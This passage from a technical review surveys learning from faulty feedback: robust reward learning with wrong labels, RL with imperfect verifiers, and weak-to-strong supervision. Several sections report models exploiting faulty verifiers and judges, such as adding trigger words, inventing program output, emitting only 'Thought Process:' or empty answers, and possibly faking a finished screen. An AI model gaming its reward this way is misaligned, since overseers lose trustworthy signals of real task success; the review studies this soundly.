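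Inserting it into the prediction shows that no label can pull on the rewards with a strength above λ. If λ is 0.1, a flipped label on the clear-cut pair in the example pulls with a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.98, and cancels about 6 correct labels instead of 55. The drawback is that a correct label on the close pair also weakens, from 0.45 to 0.1.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with single choices and a finite number of situations, the squared error of the learned reward is at most a constant times

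4s/n + C/n,

where n is the number of labels, s is the number of wrong ones, and C depends on the size of the problem. The wrong labels can be anywhere, even where a saboteur would put them. But the bound shrinks to zero only if s grows more slowly than n. With 100 wrong labels in 10,000, the first term is 0.04, and with 1,000 in a million it is 0.004. If 10% of the labels are always wrong, it stays at 0.4 however many labels the teacher gives. A fixed error rate, which is what most experiments use and what one would expect from a tired or careless person, is therefore outside the guarantee. R3M may still work there, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

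In the robot experiments, Bukharin and colleagues tested how much it matters which comparisons are mislabeled. In one condition, they flipped labels only on the pairs with the largest differences in task reward. The table compares the standard fit with R3M. A score of 1 means the policy performed as well as one trained on the task reward.

| Share of labels flipped | Half-cheetah, standard | Half-cheetah, R3M | Ant, standard | Ant, R3M | Hopper, standard | Hopper, R3M |
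|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

With 25% of labels flipped at random, four times as much feedback would make up for the errors. When the flipped 25% were the clearest pairs, the policies learned almost nothing, and R3M recovered little of the loss. R3M's advantage over the standard fit was larger when the flips fell mostly on close pairs. At a medium level of such flips, it raised the ant's score from 0.67 to 0.85 and the hopper's from 0.41 to 0.65. R3M did better than the standard fit in every condition except the half-cheetah with the fewest flips, but the spreads often overlapped.

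Bukharin and colleagues also applied R3M to the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. They combined it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. One data set compared answers in conversations and the other compared summaries of Reddit posts. A program can't check the results of either task, so another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged the outputs. It rated the DPO model's answers better than the starting model's in 59.9% of conversations, and adding R3M raised this to 64.1%. For summaries, R3M raised the rate from 57.7% to 62.1%. Each task had 800 test prompts, so gaps of about four points could be partly luck.

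Nobody had added errors to these labels, so the improvement suggests that some of the original human labels were wrong. R3M assigned a positive correction to 1.2% of the conversation labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude agreed with those labels less often than with the rest. But these shares depend on the designer's choice of λ and are not measured error rates.

### Teachers with other faults

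B-Pref, a set of simulated teachers by Lee and colleagues, includes several faults besides flipped labels. The mistaken teacher reverses labels at random, and the skipping teacher skips pairs in which both clips are poor. The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so most of its mistakes are on clips of similar quality. When the equal teacher declares a tie, each clip gets a label of one half, which pulls their learned rewards together. The short-sighted teacher gives each step 90% of the weight of the next one, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip account for about 65% of the judgement.

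Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an older algorithm with these teachers. Both algorithms performed well when teachers skipped comparisons or declared ties, but often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers.

Cheng and colleagues later used the same teachers to compare RIME and PEBBLE with MRN, a method designed to learn from fewer labels. The table gives scores for the four-legged walker and success rates for hammering. The last row is the average over the five error rates.

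| Teacher | Walker, PEBBLE | Walker, MRN | Walker, RIME | Hammer, PEBBLE | Hammer, MRN | Hammer, RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 620 | 683 | 678 | 37% | 67% | 56% |
| Equal | 743 | 667 | 784 | 53% | 44% | 54% |
| Skipping | 776 | 653 | 756 | 55% | 52% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 623 | 526 | 688 | 48% | 42% | 71% |
| Mistaken | 209 | 140 | 416 | 26% | 6% | 42% |

MRN did best on both tasks with a perfect teacher and worst on both with every other one. A researcher who tested only with perfect labels would have picked the method that tolerates faults least. Some of the gaps between methods are much smaller than the spread between runs, which often exceeded 30 percentage points on hammering, so the exact order in each row is uncertain. But on the walker, all three methods did much worse with the mistaken teacher than with the others.

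### Ratings that are one step off: R4

A teacher can also rate each clip separately, for example as bad, neutral or good. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes R4, a method that learns from such ratings. R4 takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by their predicted total reward, and reduces the squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. It uses a smooth approximation of the ranking, so the ranks change gradually as the reward model changes.

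R4 was tested with wrong ratings on one task, balancing a double pendulum with four rating classes. With 80% of the ratings wrong, it did about as well as an older rating method with 10% wrong. The 80% isn't directly comparable to the 50% limit for flipped labels, because each wrong rating was off by only one class, up or down with equal probability.

Such errors are mild when translated into comparisons. Suppose one clip is in class 1 and a better one is in class 2. At 80% error, each clip keeps its class 20% of the time, moves up one class 40% of the time, and moves down one class 40% of the time. Their order reverses only if the worse clip moves up and the better one moves down, which happens in 16% of cases. They tie in another 16%, and the order is right in the remaining 68%. The order of clips two or more classes apart never reverses, and those are the clear-cut comparisons, where errors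 do the most damage.

Kharyal and colleagues explain the result similarly. Squared error leads the model to fit the average rating a clip would receive, and a class 1 clip whose rating is equally likely to move up or down still averages 1. R4 can therefore recover the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average, but consistently higher ratings for worse clips would mislead it.

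Eight people also rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a hopping robot, or both. Most had a background in computing or AI. With 100 ratings per person, R4's policies averaged 1,410 on the hopper, compared with 724 for the older method. On the arm, they did only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. The participants used between 4 and 12 rating classes. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar task rewards, which a simulated teacher would not do. Some of these differences may be mistakes, but the participants may also have noticed something that the task reward leaves out.

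### Error or difference of taste

The same doubt applies to the most striking error rate in this research. Cheng and colleagues asked five students who knew nothing about robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by comparing clips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. With only 100 labels, RIME trained the robot to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

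The students probably didn't reverse 40% of their labels at random, because the 100 labels would then have been worth about as much as four correct ones, and four comparisons seem too few to teach a backflip. More likely, many of the contradictions were on close pairs, or the students judged backflips by different criteria from those in the experts' formula. Likewise, the online workers who compared Atari clips for T-REX were wrong only when measured against the game score.

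Such error rates measure how often people disagree with a formula. Measuring how often two people disagree with each other requires no formula, but the result is just as ambiguous. If each pair has a right label and two people independently get it wrong at rate p, they disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the pairs. At 20% error they disagree on 32%, and at 40% on 48%, close to the 50% expected from random labels. We can estimate p from the disagreement rate, but only if the same assumptions hold. They fail when people share a misconception and so agree on the wrong label, or when people have different tastes and disagree without either being mistaken.

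Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, tried to separate mistaken labels from real differences in preference. They simulated 30 users who labelled clips of walking and running robots as good or bad. Each user weighted three qualities differently, such as stable posture, a straight course and the right speed, and approved of a clip if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. Suppose a clip scores 0.9 for posture and 0.2 for speed. A user who gives posture 80% of the weight and speed 20% scores it 0.76 and approves, while one with the opposite weights scores it 0.34 and disapproves. If a single reward model were trained on both labels, they would conflict as if one had been flipped.

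The PREC method instead learns a few reward models, one for each group of users with similar tastes. It assigns every user to the model that best predicts their labels, retrains each model mainly on its group's labels, and repeats both steps. Each group then gets its own policy. Random errors average out within a group because its members otherwise tend to agree, while the separate models preserve differences between groups.

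Each user labelled only 50 or 100 clips. Kim and colleagues scored the policy serving each user with that user's own weights, because users with different tastes have no common task reward. With three or five groups, PREC did better than either one policy for everybody or a separate policy for each user, both on average and for the least satisfied 30% of users. This largely held when they added a mixture of the B-Pref faults that changed 16% or 28% of the labels. The separate policies did poorly because each had too few labels to average out the errors.

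The users were all simulated, and their tastes never changed. The designer also has to choose the number of groups. The method treats minority tastes as errors if there are too few groups, and if there are too many, each group has few labels with which to correct real errors. Grouping also can't detect a mistake that many people share. If a third of the users wrongly believe that a stiff gait is safer, their labels will be consistent with one another, and PREC will train a separate reward model and policy for them.

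## Language models trained on wrong rewards

In mathematics and programming, preference labels are often unnecessary because a program can mark each answer right or wrong. Developers use these marks to train language models to reason, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a question, a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The verifier takes the place of the teacher. It may compare the final answer with an answer key, run the model's code against tests, or be another language model acting as a judge.

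### From a wrong answer key to a wrong reward

Suppose the answer to a problem is 15, but the person who wrote the key put 12. The verifier then gives 1 to every answer of 12 and 0 to every other answer, including the correct one. This single mistake affects the rewards every time the model attempts the problem.

Rejecting a correct answer is a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is a false positive. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Together they determine the discrimination J, which the report has so far applied to teachers:

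J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate.

If random errors reverse every mark with probability p, both rates equal p and J is 1 − 2p, as before.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as 0.5 when the key has 1/2. Test suites more often err by accepting programs that fail in cases the tests don't cover. Language models acting as judges also tend to accept wrong answers, and some have approved an answer consisting of a single colon. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model judging the same test rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

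### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* what J implies for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

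Suppose a group contains five correct answers and five wrong ones.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Average advantage, correct | Average advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | −0.4 | −0.41 | +0.41 |

In the second row, the verifier accepts six answers, so the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each accepted answer has an advantage of +0.82 and each rejected one has −1.22. The verifier accepts four of the five correct answers, so the average advantage of a correct answer is +0.41. In the last row, the same verdicts favour the wrong answers.

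Let w be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of the analysis, w changes at a rate of

−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η sets the speed of training and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, w falls towards zero and the model learns. If J is zero, training has no direction and w only drifts at random. If J is below zero, w rises towards 1 and performance collapses. The formula also gives no change when w is exactly 1, because a model that never finds a correct answer gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce.

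On this account, errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J stays positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. The earlier calculation gave four times as much feedback when 1 − 2p was 0.5. The figures differ because the formula based on J includes only the average movement, not the random scatter around it, which takes extra feedback to average out.

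They tested the prediction by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and adding random errors to the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table shows the share it solved after 1,410 training steps.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
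| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. At a J of −0.1, the model lost nearly all of its ability. Part of that loss may have come from the training software, which gave a reward of 0 to answers that ran too long and so may have added further false negatives.

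The claim about the final result has less support. The models trained with errors were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the curves would have ended with more training.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 also show that J doesn't determine everything, since false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formula's predictions for late in training, but those predictions favour the verifier that makes only false positives, which did worse. The formula does explain the result early in training. If the model solves a problem 13% of the time, a verifier that makes only false negatives rarely gives a reward, so σ is small and the pull towards correct answers is 2.3 times as strong as with only false positives.

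Many training setups add a penalty for moving away from the original model, called a KL penalty. In the same analysis, training then stops where the reward and the penalty balance. Random errors weaken the reward signal, which moves that point closer to the original model, so they can lower the final accuracy as well as slow training.

### Conflicting results

Gupta and Joshi report a favourable 2025 result by Lv and colleagues. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, started at 4.8% on MATH-500 and reached 75.9% with correct rewards. With the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, it still reached 72.0%, although J averaged only 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions. The J of 0.4 in that case should only have slowed its learning.

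Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on basic Python problems with three tests each. Reversing every result for 10% of the groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point. Reversing 10% of the marks for individual answers or individual tests lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points (Gupta and Joshi give the upper figure as 4.7).

Zhu and Kang (2026) report the least favourable results in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They put wrong answers in the answer key instead of reversing rewards. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, and they found no threshold below which the errors were harmless.

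| Error | Model | Loss compared with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 points |
| Rewards reversed on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B | collapse |
| Rewards reversed for 10% of groups | Qwen3 8B | 0.9 points |
| Rewards reversed for 10% of individual answers | Qwen3 8B | 3.6 points |
| 10% of individual test results reversed | Qwen3 8B | 4.6 points |
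| 10% of the answer key wrong | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 points |
| 100% of the answer key wrong | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 points |

The last two rows are averages over five mathematics tests. The losses are not directly comparable because the tasks, models and training periods differ, but they show that the error rate alone explains little.

### What differs between the studies

In GRPO, errors that cover a whole group of answers do less harm than errors scattered within it. If the model writes eight answers to a hard question and all are wrong, reversing the whole group's rewards turns eight 0s into eight 1s. The rewards are still equal, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. If each reward instead has its own 10% chance of being reversed, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer gets a 1. If exactly one does, its advantage is +2.65, the same as a single correct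 answer would have received. The resulting updates have no consistent direction, so they cancel out over a long training run but add a lot of noise to a short one.

Reversing every reward in a group with both right and wrong answers flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average gradient is 80% as large as it would be with correct rewards and points the same way. Plesner and colleagues redrew the reversals each time a problem came up, so the model could recover from a bad update the next time.

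Their measurements are less precise than the table suggests, because they tested on only 90 problems and most of the results for individual errors come from one or two training runs. With 20% of groups reversed, the observed loss was still under one point, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With 40% reversed, performance dropped substantially.

Random rewards improve some models much more than others, and researchers still disagree about why. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Random rewards have a J of zero, so they could not have taught Qwen which answers were correct. One explanation is that the test was already in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of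 each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another is that a detail of the training algorithm strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in computer code. Either way, a high score on an old test after training on faulty rewards is weak evidence that the model learned from them.

Part of Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 4.8% to above 70% probably came from learning how to present an answer, which a model can learn from very poor feedback. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Tolerance of random errors may therefore be less general than the number of studies suggests.

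The supposedly wrong data also contained correct answers. An earlier study had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an answer key made from the model's own mistakes and found that it performed within 5% of a model trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposed mistakes and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program didn't recognise a correct answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang used a stronger language model to find further valid answers, checked samples by hand, and removed 16.4% of the data. After training on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answers, the model scored 9% lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct ones.

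The model trained on an answer key that was wrong on every problem did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. It still solved many problems, so in that narrow sense it surpassed its teacher, but the ability came from its earlier training. Correct keys would have improved it more, and random answers in the key left it worse than before training.

An answer key made from a model's own mistakes is especially harmful. The verifier then rejects every correct answer and accepts a wrong one that the model already tends to give, so J is negative. The model earned 149% more reward on these keys than on correct ones, because it kept giving the answers they contained. A random wrong number in the key would rarely match anything the model writes, so the question would usually yield no reward, and any reward would go to a wrong answer.

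The length and form of training matter as well. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with random reversals, a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, where losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Those experiments left out clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the model. In a short test, restoring it recovered about 6 points. A model with a positive J may therefore still not reach the same accuracy in the amount of training its developers can give it.

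These differences explain most of the conflict. Qwen models can tolerate much random reversal, although it slows their learning and may lower their accuracy in a run of fixed length. That result does not carry over to wrong answer keys, which repeat the same error on the same question. Zhu and Kang's claim that no amount of such errors is safe rests on the steady decline across error rates, since the 1.5-point loss at 10% would by itself be hard to distinguish from chance on tests of this size. J does not explain Llama's collapse at 30%.

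Evidence from real human mistakes supports Zhu and Kang's concern. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, where people had written the reference queries. Two of the researchers checked each example, one proposing corrections and the other verifying them, and found errors in 372 (62%). The team then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and the corrected examples. Training on the originals gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Because most of the original examples were wrong, this doesn't show how much a few mistakes would lower accuracy.

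### Training towards the verifier's mistakes

Rad and colleagues analyze random errors, which the model cannot cause or avoid. But many real errors depend on what the model writes. For example, if a judge approves every answer containing a certain word, the model can earn the reward by using that word.

Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing "python". The model solves 30% of its problems, and 1% of its answers contain the word. The false-positive rate is about 1% and J is 0.99, so the verifier looks nearly perfect. But an answer with the word always gets a reward of 1, while an answer without it gets that reward only 30% of the time. Training therefore makes the word more common. Once it appears in every answer, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is 0, although the verifier hasn't changed.

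Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran experiments of this kind on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models and added one deliberate fault at a time to an otherwise correct verifier. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies for two of the faults:

| Verifier | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% |
| Also accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
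| Also accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

With "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and calculated much as before. Its answers soon earned full reward whether or not they were correct, so the reward could not improve it further. With "python", it wrote a program and made up the output. For the sum above, it answered −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637. Training rewarded this way of answering, which replaced the step-by-step arithmetic that had worked.

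The size of the drop depended on how often the model used the word at the start, since a word it never writes cannot spread, and on how far an answer with the word outscored the rest of its group. When the verifier accepted the word only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

A verifier with a lower error rate can even do more harm. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted wrong answers both above and below the true value stopped the model from improving, while a version with fewer errors, all on one side, made the model collapse. This is probably because one-sided errors pull the model away from the correct answer, whereas errors on both sides leave it in the middle of the answers the verifier rewards.

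Systematic false negatives are usually less dangerous than systematic false positives, because the model gets more reward by avoiding them. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a certain mathematical notation, the model stopped using the notation and eventually did about as well as with a correct verifier. When it rejected correct answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. Training thus tends to remove systematic false negatives and multiply systematic false positives. If the model can't avoid a false negative, though, it gets no reward for being right and may stop improving.

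Gupta and Joshi found similar behaviour with verifiers that nobody had deliberately broken. One language model judge tended to approve answers that began with a phrase typical of careful reasoning, and 94% of the outputs from the model trained on its verdicts were just "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Training on human approval can likewise raise approval without raising correctness.

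Not every systematic false positive leads to this. In one study, incomplete program tests accepted some wrong solutions. Training reward rose by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and wrongly accepted solutions did not become more common over 800 steps. The gaps in the tests probably differed from problem to problem, so the model had no single trick to learn. In a further experiment with eight deliberately biased judges, the model began exploiting six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two, so a short trial run may miss the problem.

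Egashira and colleagues found that occasionally replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one helped only partly. When they used the correct verifier every ten steps, models that would have stopped improving eventually caught up. To prevent collapse, they had to use it every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the rewarded word.

A better judge can help too. Plesner and colleagues replaced the program tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 when trained with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, smaller than the model being trained, it reached only 0.704, still well above its score of 0.487 before training. These were single runs, and the judges differed in their pattern of errors as well as in accuracy.

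### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

Rewards can be adjusted for a judge's errors if its error rates are known. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried this with an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A program can rarely tell whether such an agent has finished a task like changing a setting, so a vision-language model judged whether the task was complete from the instruction and the final screenshot.

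The corrected reward is

(r − false-positive rate) / J,

where r is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. This extends the division by 1 − 2p to a judge whose two error rates differ. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, so J is 0.7. An accepted attempt earns 0.8/0.7 = 1.14, and a rejected one earns −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. A successful attempt then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a failed one averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. These are the averages that a perfect judge would give.

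Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to estimate the error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux. This required correct labels for those tasks. The researchers then trained on the other two thirds and on tasks from other collections. The table gives success rates on three independent tests, one for each operating system.

| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
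| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even the uncorrected verdicts improved the agent on every test. According to the paper's conclusion, they slightly reduced performance on the Linux test, but its figures show a gain of at least 10 points. Corrected rewards did better in all six comparisons. The agents were not compared with the judge at carrying out the tasks, so the results show that a fallible judge's verdicts can improve an agent, but not that the agent surpassed the judge.

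It is less clear why the correction helped. For an agent trained on one operating system, the correction shifts and stretches every reward in the same way, so the behaviour that earned the most on average before it still earns the most afterwards, as Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge. The correction should matter more when a single agent trains on all three systems, because it puts judges with different error rates on a common scale. Yet the gains there were only 1.4 to 2.0 points, compared with 1.4 to 8.5 for the separate agents. Much of the improvement may therefore come from larger rewards, which can speed up training, or from chance differences between runs. The results table does not show how much the runs varied.

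In GRPO, the same adjustment would have no effect if applied before the group comparison, because subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or scaling applied to every reward. Methods for GRPO therefore apply their corrections after the comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that these corrections raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers in one study and by up to 6.7 points in another.

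Zhu and Kang found that such a correction did not help with wrong answer keys, even when they supplied the true share of wrong keys. The correction assumes that errors are equally likely on every question. If the correct answer is 15 but the key says 12, the correction can change the size of the rewards, but 12 still earns more than 15.

The correction also becomes inaccurate if the agent's behaviour changes the error rates. The computer-use judge sees only the final screenshot, so an agent might learn to leave the screen looking as if the task were finished. Suppose this raises the false-positive rate from 20% to 60% while the correction still uses 20%. A failed attempt then earns an average of (0.6 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.57 instead of 0. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, which would reveal such a change.

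## Weak supervisors training stronger models

In the previous section, a model whose answer key was wrong on every problem still solved many of them by drawing on its earlier training. A supervisor could use this effect deliberately, because labels too poor to teach a skill may still bring out one the learner already has. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI began this line of research in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to find out how people could supervise AI systems that know more than people do. Such systems did not yet exist, so they used a small language model as the supervisor and a much larger one as the student.

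### The experiment and its measure

The experiment has four steps:

1. A small pretrained model trains on correct labels for half of the data and becomes the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels the other half, making mistakes.
3. A large pretrained model, the student, trains on these labels.
4. A copy of the large model trains on correct labels instead. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

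PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that ran its own experiments, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of zero.

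PGR doesn't account for how well the student could do the task before training on the weak labels. Suppose the large model is right 72% of the time without any training on the task, and training on weak labels lowers this to 70%. The labels have made the model worse, but the PGR is still 50%.

### Language tasks, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. The table shows how much the students recovered by simply training on the weak labels.

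| Task | What the model predicts | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | One of two labels, such as whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

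Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less of it in chess, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any training on the puzzles. Training in stages, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, improved the chess results, but the same approach brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

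Reward modelling gave the weakest results, though it is the task most relevant to reinforcement learning, because chatbots are trained on reward models' scores. Burns and colleagues measured only how often the reward models picked the right reply. They did not train a policy on the scores, so they did not test whether a policy would learn to exploit the reward models' systematic errors.

Recovery improved by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first trained to predict the text of the replies, without seeing which ones people preferred. Burns and colleagues suggest that this made the task more prominent in the student's internal representations. But some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have helped the student.

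### Letting the student disagree

Plain training pushes the student towards the supervisor's label even when the student has good reason to think it is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss, which changes the target for each example to

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer,

where the student's answer is rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, α rises to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, and the student gives it 20%. Under plain training the target is 0.9. With the confidence loss it is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so the student hardly has to change its mind.

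This raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization*, a summary for general readers, reports that the model trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performs somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, whose own answers are less reliable. It also uses outside information by moving the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch count as true, which is correct only because the researchers had balanced the data. This adjustment made little difference on most tasks but a significant one on a few.

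### Calling up knowledge the student already has

Burns and colleagues propose that the labels show the student which of the things it already knows to report, rather than teaching it the task. If so, labels that contain errors can still lead the student to correct answers, provided it already knows how to do the task.

One of their tests supports this explanation. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on correct labels, and it averaged 72% accuracy. When the large model had first trained on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on correct labels. Training on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity. The test is useful only for diagnosis, because the probe itself needs correct labels.

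Theoretical work has found similar effects in simpler models. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and use its own broader pretraining for hard features that the teacher cannot capture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that a student can surpass its supervisor even if it starts out less accurate. It gives the example of a student that goes from 60% to 75% accuracy under a supervisor with 70%, and proposes complementary knowledge as the explanation. Only the supervisor starts out trained on the task, but the student may have knowledge that the supervisor lacks.

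### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The student could also learn to predict what the supervisor would say, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues looked for this in several ways.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports how often the student agreed with its supervisor. A student that was always right would agree with a 60% accurate supervisor on 60% of the examples. If they agree on 75%, the student must share the supervisor's mistakes on at least 15% of the examples. After plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors. The confidence loss reduced the copying. In a few of its most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. These students met the stricter standard for surpassing a teacher, which is to depart from the teacher's feedback and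 be right.

They also tracked accuracy during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the peak would have improved recovery by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. But finding that peak requires correct labels, which a real supervisor of a more capable system would not have. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of small networks, where the student corrects labels early on and gets worse with overtraining.

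Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This may be because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to reproduce from limited data.

Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers, the students, on labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. The classifiers read the internal activity of a language model that had been given science questions.

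| Errors in the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The student can reproduce all of them, because the supervisor uses a subset of the student's features | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Random reversals | Student much more accurate than the labels |
| Reproducible errors plus random reversals | Student about as accurate as the supervisor was before the reversals |

In the last case, the student averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as the chess networks kept the mistakes that most players shared. Weak-model errors lie between the first two cases. Students in the main experiments typically improved at first and then began to learn the errors, but with random reversals they often kept improving throughout.

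Geometry helps to explain this. Treat each complete set of answers as a point in space, and suppose the student can only produce answers that lie on a flat surface, which includes the correct ones. Training on the supervisor's labels moves the student to the nearest point on that surface. By Pythagoras' theorem,

(supervisor's error)² = (student's error)² + (their disagreement)².

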